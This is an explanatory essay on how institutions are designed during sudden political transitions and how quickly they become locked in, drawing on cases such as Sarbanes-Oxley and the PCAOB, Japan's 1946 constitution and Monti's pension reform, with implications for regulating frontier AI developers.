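# How institutions are designed during sudden political transitions, how quickly their rules become hard to change, and what this means for governing AI developers

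## What a sudden transition is, and what it means for a rule to be locked in

Political institutions are the rules and organisations through which a society governs itself, such as constitutions, electoral systems, courts, ministries and regulators. They usually change slowly, because the people with the power to change them tend to benefit from them. A sudden transition is a short period, started by a regime's fall or a crisis, when rules that normally cannot be changed become open to change. Governments have used such periods to write constitutions and electoral laws and to create oversight bodies (organisations that check the conduct of others, such as commissions, regulators, auditors and courts). Some of these arrangements last for generations, while others lapse soon after the next parliament meets.

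Political scientists, lawyers and economists have studied the difference for decades, mostly in revolutions, new constitutions and welfare programmes. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have been writing rules for them since 2023, and a serious accident could lead to many more within weeks.

### Critical junctures

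A critical juncture is a short period in which people's choices are unusually likely to shape institutions for a long time afterwards. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period has to be short relative to the time before that outcome arrives, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. In normal times, economic, cultural and organisational pressures leave leaders few workable options. During a juncture those pressures weaken, so leaders have more workable options and their choice among them matters for longer.

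A sudden transition is a critical juncture for some institutions but not others. The party system may be open to change while the courts or the wage-bargaining system carry on as before, so the term only makes sense when applied to a particular institution. A juncture also doesn't have to end in change. Capoccia and Kelemen call it a near miss when reformers narrowly lose, and they want researchers to study these cases because anyone who looks only at successful reforms cannot tell which decisions made the difference.

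They offer two tests of how critical a juncture was. The "probability jump" is the rise in the chance of the outcome, with extra credit if that chance ends up close to certainty. The "temporal leverage" is the length of the juncture's effects compared with the length of the juncture itself. They combine the two like this:

criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln (T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is the probability after it. T₁ is the juncture's duration, T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term 1 − ln P₂ equals 1 when the outcome has become certain and grows as P₂ falls, so a jump in probability that leaves the outcome in doubt scores lower. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from ranking highest only because they happened long before the outcome.

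Capoccia and Kelemen compare two decisions. One, made years before an outcome, raises the outcome's probability from 0.1 to 0.6. The other, made hours before, raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The probability part of their formula comes to about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, without counting the early decision's longer reach. The formula is meant to make people state what they are claiming. Capoccia and Kelemen don't want historians to calculate scores with it, because nobody can put exact probabilities on the past.

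January 1933 in Germany does well on both tests. In an account that draws on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, a return to full democracy was already out of reach that month, but a military regime was still a real alternative to a Nazi one, and about a dozen men decided the outcome. One month of choices led to a regime that lasted twelve years, a ratio of 1 to 144.

Their other case is much less dramatic, but probably more useful to anyone who drafts rules. Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effects. National judges gained the Court's support in domestic disputes, litigants gained a way to challenge national policies, and the Court gained a steady flow of cases from which to build its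 case law. Each group strengthened European law for its own reasons. In its famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, the Court held that individuals can rely on European law in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen rate those rulings as a far less critical moment, because a Court with the same motive and a steady supply of cases might well have reached the same conclusions a few years later. They admit that a full test would need more room than their article has, so their rating is a reasoned judgement based on other scholars' work, not a measurement.

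Some scholars think choice matters less. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson treat a critical juncture as a major event that upsets the balance of power and magnifies existing institutional differences. In their view, conditions before the shock explain most of the outcome. Capoccia's later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures*, responds with the example of Britain's 1832 Reform Act, which changed representation in Parliament. Demand for reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and fading in good ones. But reform came only after a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, in which the personal choices of Peel and Wellington mattered greatly.

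The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Capoccia accepts that earlier conditions fix the range of options, and the structural writers do not deny that people choose. The remaining difference matters for prediction because, if earlier conditions largely determine the outcome, a commission that succeeded in one country will often disappoint when copied in another, even when the timing is good.

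### Path dependence, lock-in and ordinary reform

A critical juncture may set off a process called path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates two uses of the phrase. In the broad use, what happened earlier affects what can happen later, which is true of nearly everything, including cases where an early step provokes a backlash. He prefers the narrow use, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. He borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's image of a tree climber who can move from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch on which she began.

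Such a process can end in lock-in. A rule is locked in when those in power would lose more than they would gain by reversing it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, reserves the term for cases in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Hardly any political rule would meet that definition, since a determined enough government can repeal almost anything. The first definition directs attention to who is in power and what they want.

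A rule can be locked in without formal legal protection. Entrenchment, in the strict sense, means making a rule formally harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a supermajority. The American Social Security programme has no such protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point out that Congress could repeal it like any other statute, and that it resists attack because the programme mobilised people to defend it. They call this "functional" entrenchment, and Franklin Roosevelt intended it. Conversely, a constitution may require a three-quarters majority for any amendment and still be discarded right after a coup.

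Between critical junctures, institutions change through ordinary reform, in constrained, adaptive steps. A long series of these steps can transform an institution completely, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a juncture produced it. A better guide is whether people who miss the chance to make the change are likely to get another. A minister who fails to pass an ordinary reform this year will have roughly the same opportunity next year, but one who fails during a critical juncture may not.

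### What opens the window

Regime collapse is the most familiar kind of sudden transition. De Groof (2019), in *The Features of Transitional Governance Today*, describes a period in which a country's constitution and institutions are suspended while temporary authorities run the state and prepare a new order. He finds such arrangements after violent conflict and, increasingly, after social crises without a war. The old guard can no longer block changes, so the drafters have unusual freedom, though their authority has an end date. In the practice De Groof surveys, from Cambodia in 1991 to Burkina Faso in 2014, transitional authorities should generally prepare the future constitutional order without locking it in, and several agreements bar transition leaders from holding office afterwards.

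In war or occupation, someone with an army may write rules that can remain in force after the army is gone. Capoccia and Kelemen give the example of a keep-right traffic rule that Paris adopted in 1794. Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and other countries. People in those countries still drive on the right, although his empire fell within a generation.

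A financial or security crisis usually leaves the government and the constitution in place, but for a while opponents are less willing to block new laws. Legislators pass these laws through the normal procedure, and a later legislature can undo them the same way. Levinson and Sachs mention the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, among the statutes whose supporters tried to reshape the politics around a reform so that it would last.

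A technological shock differs from all of these because the technology being governed keeps changing. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that the first institutions for AI matter especially because they will shape how governments see and act on the technology, yet nobody can forecast well what kind of governance it will need. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that arrangements for advanced AI are taking shape without much African input and will be hard to reverse once established.

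The opening may also close for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to, including the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He says it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives, and recommends acting early to keep options open. His argument is about the future, and no past cases can confirm it yet.

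A gradual rise in AI capabilities is probably not a critical juncture either. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude slow, cumulative causes, even those that end in a tipping point, because they create no short period in which a decision matters unusually much. A single incident that changes how legislators vote within a month fits the definition better.

### Four things that can survive separately

When people say that a reform "survived", they may mean any of four things: the text of the rule is still in force, the body it created still exists, that body is still independent, or the conduct the rule was meant to change has changed. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

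Suppose an interim cabinet creates a Public Contracts Commission by decree. The Commission has five members with seven-year terms, its own budget, and the power to suspend any government contract awarded without competitive bidding. The elected government that follows keeps the Commission and publicly praises it, but moves its budget into the finance ministry and amends one clause so that suspensions need the finance minister's signature, which the minister never gives. Three years later, the Commission still has its name and most of its original decree, but it has lost its power and independence, and ministers again give contracts to their friends.

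The opposite failure is also possible. If parliament had abolished the Commission, but foreign lenders had meanwhile made competitive bidding a condition of their loans, the practice would have continued without the Commission.

Latin America has many examples of weak institutions. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of weakness. A rule is insignificant if people comply with it but would behave the same way without it. Non-compliance occurs when the state doesn't enforce a rule or fails to win cooperation with it. Instability occurs when politicians replace rules too often for any to become established. The book cites Gretchen Helmke's work on Argentina, where Supreme Court judges had secure tenure on paper but knew for much of the twentieth century that a president could push them out. The judges tended to side with a president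 early in the term and shift towards the expected successor as the term neared its end. A study of the constitutional text alone would have rated the court as independent.

Brinks and colleagues also note that governments in such settings can make real changes by enforcing rules differently without rewriting them. Counts of repealed laws will therefore understate how many reforms have failed, because they miss those that failed in this less visible way.

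### Hazard rate and reversal cost

The hazard rate is the chance that a rule or body ends in a given year, given that it has survived until then. Suppose a hundred countries each set up an anti-corruption commission in the same year. Twenty close in the first year, so the hazard rate is 20 per cent. In the second year, eight of the remaining eighty close, so the rate is 10 per cent. Fifty are left at the start of the tenth year, and one closes that year, so the rate is 2 per cent.

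A hazard rate may fall because each institution becomes less likely to close as it ages. But it would also fall if the weakest commissions closed first and the fifty survivors had been sturdy from the start, even if no single commission became safer. A falling rate alone therefore doesn't prove that institutions become more secure with age.

Reversal cost is the total political, legal and practical burden a successor would face in undoing a rule. Suppose a new government would gain 10 points from scrapping a licensing scheme. One month after the scheme begins, the burden of repeal is 2 points for parliamentary trouble, 1 for lawsuits and 1 for administrative work. The total of 4 is less than the gain, so the government repeals the scheme. If the scheme instead lasts five years, licensed firms will lobby for it, licence holders will have claims to compensation, and three ministries will rely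 on it for their records. The burdens are then 6, 4 and 3 points. Their total of 13 exceeds the gain, so the scheme is locked in. If an election then brings in a party that would gain 20 points from repeal, the scheme is in danger again, even though its text is unchanged.

Some arrangements stay easy to reverse for a long time. Pierson cites Britain's move to the metric system, where switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everybody to switch at once, which a government is well placed to organize.

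### Two kinds of speed

"How quickly" can refer to the time it takes to adopt a rule or the time it takes for the rule to become hard to reverse. The second can be much longer. The European Court of Justice announced its doctrines on the force of European law in two judgments, in 1963 and 1964, but national courts and governments accepted them gradually. By Capoccia and Kelemen's account, the doctrines were not established across the whole Community until 1979, some fifteen years later. By contrast, a constitutional clause with a supermajority requirement has a legal barrier to reversal from its first day, though the barrier only works if people continue to respect the constitution.

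For a period between adoption and lock-in, a rule is fully in force but still easy to undo. An interim government that holds power for eighteen months can write many rules and hand nearly all of them to its successors before the rules are locked in.

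## How rules and oversight bodies are written in a hurry

A government that adopts new rules within weeks of a shock usually takes most of the text from existing proposals. The process tends to follow the same order. First, the shock weakens the people who could have blocked a change. Drafters then adapt the existing proposals, add other groups' demands to win votes, and leave the hardest questions for a new body to decide. Finally, they put the result into whatever legal form is available.

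### From the shock to a draft

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He describes three "streams" that develop largely independently. The first is problems, which gain and lose attention as accidents, statistics and complaints arise. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists circulate and revise for years, often while nobody in power is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change lets someone join all three. Kingdon calls the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs", and they often favour a proposal long before they find a problem it could address. The window closes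 when attention moves on, when key officials leave, or sometimes because nobody has a workable proposal ready.

Drafters who are short of time reuse old texts. A minister with three weeks to act cannot commission a study, but can ask the department for proposals it has already written. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. Constitution-writers also borrow from abroad. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, observe that states are most open to foreign models during a crisis.

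A shock also changes who can block decisions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, compared responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic for lessons on AI governance. It found that emergencies temporarily concentrate authority in a few people and let officials seen as legitimate bypass those who normally hold a veto. In 2008, existing central banks and finance ministries could use that freedom, and even the new Financial Stability Board succeeded an existing forum. COVID-19 caused more than 7 million officially recorded deaths but led to few lasting international mechanisms, because the World Health Organization lacked enforcement powers and governments disputed both the origin of the disease and the experts' advice. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. Three selected cases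 cannot prove that, but it fits Kingdon's account well.

Drafters still need votes, and they often get them by bundling unrelated demands. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, gives the example of Spain in 1978, where the parties traded concessions on the Church, the autonomy of the provinces and economic policy until most of them could accept the whole package. Czechoslovakia's politicians had much less to trade after 1989 because the future of the federation overshadowed every other issue, and the country split.

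Some questions are too technical or too divisive to settle in time, so drafters create a body to decide them later. Congress did this after the 2008 crisis when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Delegation gets the law passed, but it moves much of the argument into rule-making, when the public has stopped paying attention and the regulated companies still have lawyers working on the issue. Writing the details into the founding text doesn't guarantee that they will last. Thailand's 1997 constitution set out many watchdog bodies in great detail, and Ginsburg and his co-authors note that a coup ended it in 2006 with little protest.

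A rule's legal form determines who must agree to it and often who can undo it. An American president can sign an executive order in a day, and the next president can revoke it just as fast. An interim cabinet can issue a decree alone but may have no say in whether parliament later keeps it. An emergency statute needs a majority in the legislature. A voluntary accord between companies needs only their consent, which they can withdraw. Several early safety promises by frontier AI developers took this form.

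### Who constrains the drafters

Elster divides the constraints on a constitution-writing assembly into upstream constraints, which come from whoever convenes the assembly or selects its members, and downstream constraints, which come from whoever must approve the text. Drafters who know that a king or a group of states can reject their text will try to make it acceptable to them.

Upstream constraints, the limits set on an assembly before it meets, are often weak. The Continental Congress told the Philadelphia convention of 1787 to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, sent it to special state conventions rather than the state legislatures, and decided that approval by nine states would be enough, although the old rule required all of them. Elster argues that an assembly meets because the old order has failed, so its members see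 little reason to obey that order. In a later essay, he adds that constituent assemblies in practice believe themselves omnipotent once they exist. The West German framers of 1949 had less freedom because they worked under military occupation, but even they resisted some of the Allies' demands for a decentralised state, partly by warning that a weak Germany would be vulnerable to the communists.

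Members of the assembly can argue, trying to change minds by appealing to facts or the public good, or they can bargain by trading concessions and making threats. Secrecy encourages bargaining because members don't have to present private interests as public ones. It also improves the arguing that does take place, because members can change their minds without losing face. In public debates, they talk about the common good and hold to their positions. A crisis adds threats from outside the chamber. In July 1789 the French king moved troops close to Versailles, where the assembly was sitting, while the assembly's leaders hinted at what the Paris crowds might do. The troops left after the Bastille fell.

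Elster argues that people rarely agree to rewrite their basic rules unless a crisis forces them to, yet a crisis is a bad time to write rules for the indefinite future. He proposes modest remedies: private committees followed by public debate, a deadline so that nobody gains by stalling, and, where the country can wait, a delay before the constitution takes effect, so that short-term party interests count for less. He would also keep the role of experts small, because he thinks political settlements tend to be more stable than technical ones.

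Ginsburg and Bisarya, whose study of constitution-making starts from Elster's paper, are less sure about deadlines. In their view, time pressure can force an agreement or break it apart. They acknowledge that they studied only completed constitutions, so their cases can't show how often deadlines make talks fail.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its audit overseer

On 2 December 2001 the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts. American auditors largely policed themselves at the time. Their overseer, the Public Oversight Board, was a private body the profession had set up in 1977 and funded. In January 2002 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, announced plans to replace the Board, and its members voted to disband.

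Congress began at close to its ordinary pace. The House passed a fairly mild bill by Representative Michael Oxley on 24 April. Senator Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, held ten hearings and wrote a tougher bill centred on a new audit overseer. His committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June, but the accounting industry and some Republicans still opposed it. On 25 June, the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July, both chambers approved a final version on 25 July, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

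The Act therefore became law 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure but 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy, and the committee had approved the core of it before most people knew that WorldCom had a problem. In Kingdon's terms, Enron supplied the problem and Sarbanes had the policy, but the politics were not favourable until WorldCom. Some of the ideas predated Enron, as the SEC had tried to ban most consulting work by auditors in 2000 and had accepted weaker limits. Other clauses were added in the rush, including a ban on company loans to executives that senators introduced during the floor debate. The final Act also covers conflicts of interest among stock analysts and prison terms for destroying documents.

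Congress left the auditing standards to the new overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Board is a nonprofit corporation funded mainly by a fee from listed companies and brokers. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC has also been able to dismiss members at will.

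In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the Board. On 30 April a House committee approved a clause to close it and move its work into the SEC, and on 22 May the House passed the budget bill containing that clause by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate on a simple majority. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the clause changed policy, not the budget. The clause would therefore have needed 60 votes, and it was removed from the bill, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. Opponents had argued in CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) that the Board doesn't draw on the federal budget. The separate funding that Congress gave the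 Board in 2002 may thus have helped to prevent a simple majority from abolishing it.

The Board's opponents have had more success without a new statute. In January 2026 the SEC cut the Board's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million and the chairman's pay by 52 per cent (SEC, 2026). Eight days later it named a new chairman and three new members (SEC, 2026), one of whom took office only in August (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). In June the Board proposed to withdraw some quality control standards from 2024, including a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By late August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

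The PCAOB is still operating. In November it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units, listed in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). Its 2027 budget is $350 million, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), or about 12 per cent below the 2025 figure. The 2002 law and the Board it created are both still in place, but the SEC controls the Board more tightly than Congress had planned.

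### Japan's constitution, February 1946

The first draft of Japan's constitution was written much faster. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the Allied occupation, initially left the work to a Japanese government committee. On 1 February 1946 a newspaper published a version of the committee's ideas, which kept most of the emperor's formal powers. MacArthur also had a deadline, because a commission of eleven Allied countries was about to start work and could have taken over the decision. He gave his staff three points to include (a limited role for the emperor, the renunciation of war and the end of feudal privilege), and about two dozen of them began writing on 4 February. Nine days later they handed a complete draft to the Japanese government, which had expected to discuss its own.

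The Americans also worked from existing texts: a policy paper from Washington, foreign constitutions from Tokyo's libraries and a liberal draft by a private group of Japanese scholars. They needed the cabinet and a newly elected parliament to accept the result. Japanese negotiators won a second chamber, and members of parliament added a right to a minimum standard of living. The emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November as an amendment to the 1889 constitution, using the old constitution's own amendment procedure. Ginsburg and his co-authors put the whole process at eight months.

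By the end of 2025 Japan had still not amended its constitution. Article 96 is part of the reason, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members of each house and then a majority in a referendum. But for a time after 2016, parties in favour of revision held two-thirds of both houses and could not agree on what to revise. By then the constitution also had defenders. Women had gained equal rights in marriage, trade unions had a guaranteed right to organise, and many voters had grown attached to Article 9, which renounces war.

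The text was also short and general enough for governments to work around. Article 9 says that Japan will never maintain armed forces, but the government founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. In 2014 the cabinet decided that these forces could, in some circumstances, help defend an ally under attack. Over seventy years, governments have changed what the article permits in practice without changing its wording.

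Japan is a risky case to generalize from. Ginsburg and colleagues treat it as an anomaly because constitutions in democracies have generally lasted longer where the public took part in adopting them, through a referendum or an elected assembly. They also report on a study of 42 constitutions written during or soon after an occupation. These were shorter-lived on average, but the difference did not hold up after controlling for other factors. Foreign authorship alone seems to be a poor guide to how long a constitution will last.

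### How long the work usually takes

Ginsburg and his co-authors drew a random sample of 150 constitutions written since 1789 and could date the start and end of the process for 148. The average process took 16 months and the median 10, with a standard deviation of 22 months. Japan's eight months was therefore fairly ordinary, although the time spent on its first draft was not. At one extreme, Myanmar's military government spent 17 years on the constitution of 2008. At the other, a new Romanian cabinet took power on 12 February 1938 and announced a new constitution. It published the text on 21 February and held a referendum on 24 February under a state of siege, with voters answering aloud. The king promulgated the constitution three days later.

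Very short and very long constitution-making processes seem to be more common outside democracies, though Ginsburg and his co-authors call this evidence anecdotal. The public has no time to organise during a fast process and stops paying attention during a very long one. Ginsburg and his co-authors don't test whether constitutions written quickly die sooner, so their figures can't be used to tell whether haste itself does harm.

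Ginsburg and his co-authors test one of Elster's main recommendations, that specially elected assemblies should write constitutions because an ordinary legislature would give itself too much power. They scored the formal powers of the legislature in each constitution from 0 to 1. Constitutions written by ordinary legislatures and by special assemblies showed no real difference, averaging 0.37 and 0.38. Those from processes that the executive dominated averaged only 0.30, a statistically significant gap. The process may not explain the whole gap, since a country that already has a strong ruler is likely to get both an executive-led process and a weak legislature. Still, the result suggests that when a constitution is written in a hurry, executive control of the drafting is a bigger worry than legislative control.

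They also question how closely constitution-making depends on crises, a link Elster calls "quite robust". Only about half of the new constitutions in their sample came within three years of a war, coup, change of regime or territory, or economic or domestic crisis. Crises are common enough that some of this overlap would have occurred by chance.

### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks legislators usually make bad laws in a crisis. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared several of the Act's requirements, including fully independent audit committees and limits on consulting by auditors, with the existing research. Most of the studies gave little reason to expect these rules to prevent fraud, and Congress had hardly discussed the rules. In her view, lawmakers under pressure to show they were acting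 took ideas that policy entrepreneurs had been promoting for years, whether or not those ideas addressed the cause of the scandals that prompted the Act. She later extended the argument to financial legislation in general, saying that legislators act when they know least about what went wrong and that the many veto points in American politics then make their mistakes hard to repeal. She proposes that such laws expire after a fixed period unless Congress reviews and renews them.

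John Coffee of Columbia replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that there is no calmer and better-informed moment to wait for. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each loses only a little from weak rules, so in ordinary times the financial industry, which is small, organised and always present, wins. Reform passes only after a crash, then erodes through delays, exemptions and tight budgets as the public loses interest, a pattern Coffee calls the "regulatory sine curve". On his account, an expiry date would help the industry most, because the industry would only have to stop a renewal when few voters cared.

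The later history of Sarbanes-Oxley closely resembles Coffee's curve. Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from an outside audit of their internal controls in 2010, and gave many newly listed companies up to five years' relief in 2012. The PCAOB's recent budgets and rule changes follow the same pattern. But the weakening of a rule doesn't show that it was worth keeping. If the audits cost small companies more than they saved investors, the 2010 exemption was the kind of correction that Romano wants, and Congress made it even though the law had no expiry date. The Board also fits her argument poorly, because Sarbanes's committee had spent months on it before the final rush. And the quality control standards that the Board now wants to withdraw date from 2024, when there was no comparable scandal, so rules written in calmer times can be just as vulnerable to reversal.

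An expiry date would have made a large difference in 2025. The PCAOB's opponents needed 60 votes in the Senate to abolish it and did not have them. If the Act had been due to expire that year, the PCAOB's defenders would probably have needed 60 votes to keep it. Romano could answer that a body worth having should be able to win renewal. We can't infer from the House vote of 215 to 214 whether the PCAOB would have done so, because members were voting on a tax and spending bill in which the PCAOB was a minor item.

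## What interim technocratic governments can and cannot do

After a regime falls, a temporary government often writes the new rules, and many of its members are judges, economists or academics with no party behind them. An interim government holds power between the end of one political order and the start of the next. A technocratic government is led by people chosen for their expertise rather than their party office. Some governments are both, but many interim governments consist of soldiers or party leaders. The government that the economist Mario Monti led in Italy from 2011 to 2013 was technocratic but not interim in this sense, because the constitution and the elected parliament stayed in place. This difference affects how long rules last, because Monti could ask parliament to vote for his reforms, while most interim governments have no elected parliament.

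### Types of temporary government

In *Between States* (1995), Yossi Shain and Juan Linz sort interim governments into four types by who holds power. In an incumbent caretaker government, the outgoing elite manages the change, as Adolfo Suárez did in Spain in 1976 and 1977. A revolutionary provisional government takes over after an uprising, as in Bangladesh in 2024. In a power-sharing government, rival factions divide the posts, as in Liberia from 2003 to 2006. An international interim government puts outsiders in charge, as when the United Nations ran East Timor from 1999 to 2002. These examples come from *Between Breakdown and the Ballot* (Buril 2026), a study for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which helps countries run elections.

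"Caretaker" can also mean a government that stays in office under ordinary constitutional rules until an election. Buril leaves these governments aside because they have a defined job and little power to change anything. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises negotiators in divided societies, also leaves them out of the definition in its guide, *Interim Governments*. The guide also excludes unelected governments that don't promise ordinary elections within a reasonable time, so a junta can't qualify just by calling itself transitional.

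*Defining and classifying technocrat‐led and technocratic governments* (McDonnell and Valbruzzi, 2014) provides the usual test for technocratic governments. On joining the government, a technocrat must never have held public office for a party, must not belong to one, and must have recognised expertise relevant to the post. A government is a "full" technocratic government if technocrats hold most of the cabinet posts and it can change policy rather than only keep things running. McDonnell and Valbruzzi found 24 governments led by technocrats in 27 EU democracies between the Second World War and June 2013, but only six full technocratic governments.

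In *Technocratic Governments*, Pastorella classes a government as technocratic if its prime minister is a technocrat. She counts 36 such governments in European democracies up to 2015, a third of them since 2009. In a statistical analysis of cabinets in 30 countries, she finds that they are more likely after scandals and recessions. Parties in trouble can let somebody else take the blame for unpopular policies, and lenders may trust an economist more than a politician facing an election. The parties can still bring the government down, and Pastorella expects them to do so once the crisis has eased or they have regained enough credibility to win an election.

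### Authority without an election

An interim government hasn't won an election, so it needs other reasons for people to obey it. The most important is usually the consent of the main parties and armed groups. IFIT recommends being "inclusive enough", which means bringing in those who could wreck the arrangement without trying to include everybody. Wide participation can't replace that consent. In Yemen's national dialogue of 2013–14, 565 delegates agreed on a federation of six regions, but the political elites never accepted the plan and the country slid into war.

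Courts can give an interim government legal cover when the constitution doesn't provide for one, as Bangladesh's Supreme Court did in 2024. They can also stop a temporary government from staying too long. In Pakistan in 2023, the outgoing government approved a new census days before it left office, which meant redrawing the voting districts and postponing the election. Buril credits a Supreme Court ruling with forcing the president and the election commission to set a date.

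Parties and judges can do little if the army turns against the government. Mali's army staged a coup in 2020 and installed a civilian president and prime minister while keeping key posts for itself. When the civilians tried to reshuffle the cabinet in 2021, Colonel Assimi Goïta arrested them and made himself president. In July 2025 his allies gave him another five years, renewable as often as necessary. Burkina Faso's interim government survived a coup in 2015, in part because African organisations and the United Nations coordinated their pressure with local unions and civil society groups. Funding from lenders also depended on following the agreed plan.

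A narrow mandate helps because people will more readily accept an unelected cabinet that has a short list of tasks and an end date. A promise not to stand in the coming election also helps, if the leaders keep it. Jeanine Áñez took over in Bolivia in 2019 to organise a new vote within three months and promised not to seek the presidency. She stayed for almost a year, partly because of the pandemic, and ran anyway. Former allies turned on her, and she withdrew about a month before the vote. In Chad, Mahamat Déby broke a similar promise and won the 2024 election with 61 per cent of the vote, although his opponents disputed the result. Leaders who break the promise can still win, but they give everyone else a reason to distrust the rules under which the election took place.

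### Why neutrality helps and the missing mandate hurts

Party politicians who write an electoral law will soon compete under it, so they have a reason to resist an independent election commission, strict spending limits or anything else that could lose them seats. Drafters who don't plan to stand for office have less to lose. They may be able to pass a rule that each party would welcome if its rivals were in power but wouldn't adopt for itself.

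An interim government's rules are easier to repeal after an election because the winners can say that voters chose them and not the drafters. Everybody also knows that the drafters will soon be gone. Henneberg's *Managing Transition* quotes the political scientist James McGuire, who writes that an interim government comes into being when it "announces the certainty of its own demise". A new government that scraps a popular statute passed by elected politicians may have to explain itself, but it can present the repeal of an unelected cabinet's decree as a return to democracy. IFIT therefore advises interim governments to be careful about policies that bind their successors, unless the agreement that created them gives them that job.

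This difficulty affects some tasks much more than others. An interim cabinet can finish releasing political prisoners, registering voters and holding an election before its successor takes office. It can also create an anti-corruption commission, but the commission will need money, appointments and cooperation from the next government every year.

An interim government can also easily lose its neutrality. In Madagascar, the transitional leader Andry Rajoelina lowered the minimum age for presidential candidates, which let him stand, and restricted candidates with more than one citizenship, which kept out an opponent. *Interim Governance Arrangements in Post-Conflict and Fragile Settings* (Forster, 2020) uses the case to show how changes that look harmless can give one candidate an advantage.

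### Monti's reforms in Italy

Monti's government shows what technocrats can achieve with the support of an elected parliament. In November 2011 the interest rate on Italy's ten-year bonds passed 7 per cent and Silvio Berlusconi resigned as prime minister. President Giorgio Napolitano asked Monti, a former European commissioner, to form a government, and Monti chose a cabinet with no party politicians. The parliament elected in 2008 stayed in place and approved the new government by 281 votes to 25 in the Senate and 556 to 61 in the Chamber of Deputies. The Northern League was the main opponent.

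Eighteen days after taking office, the cabinet adopted an emergency decree that included a pension reform by the labour minister, Elsa Fornero. The decree raised the standard pension age, which reached 67 in 2019, and tied later increases to life expectancy. It replaced an early-retirement scheme with one that required about 42 years of contributions for men and 41 for women. It also based all pension rights earned from 2012 onwards on the contributions workers paid. An earlier non-party government, under Lamberto Dini, had introduced that method in 1995 but exempted people with at least 18 years of contributions.

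An Italian emergency decree retroactively loses its force unless parliament turns it into law within 60 days. Parliament did so on 22 December, with votes from both Berlusconi's party and the centre-left Democratic Party. This gave the reform the same legal rank as any other statute, so a future government would need a majority in both houses to undo it. It also made the two largest parties jointly responsible, so they couldn't easily attack the reform as imposed by outsiders, as the Northern League could.

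Some workers who had agreed to leave their jobs before the reform were left with neither a wage nor a pension, and later governments passed a series of exemptions for them. In 2015 the Constitutional Court struck down a freeze on inflation increases for many pensions, and the government repaid only part of the money. But the same court refused to allow a referendum on repealing the main reform, because the constitution bars referendums on budget laws. The League and the Five Star Movement, which had both campaigned against the reform, entered government together in 2018 and introduced a three-year scheme that let people retire at 62 with 38 years of contributions. Later governments replaced it with narrower schemes, and in 2025 the standard pension age was still 67.

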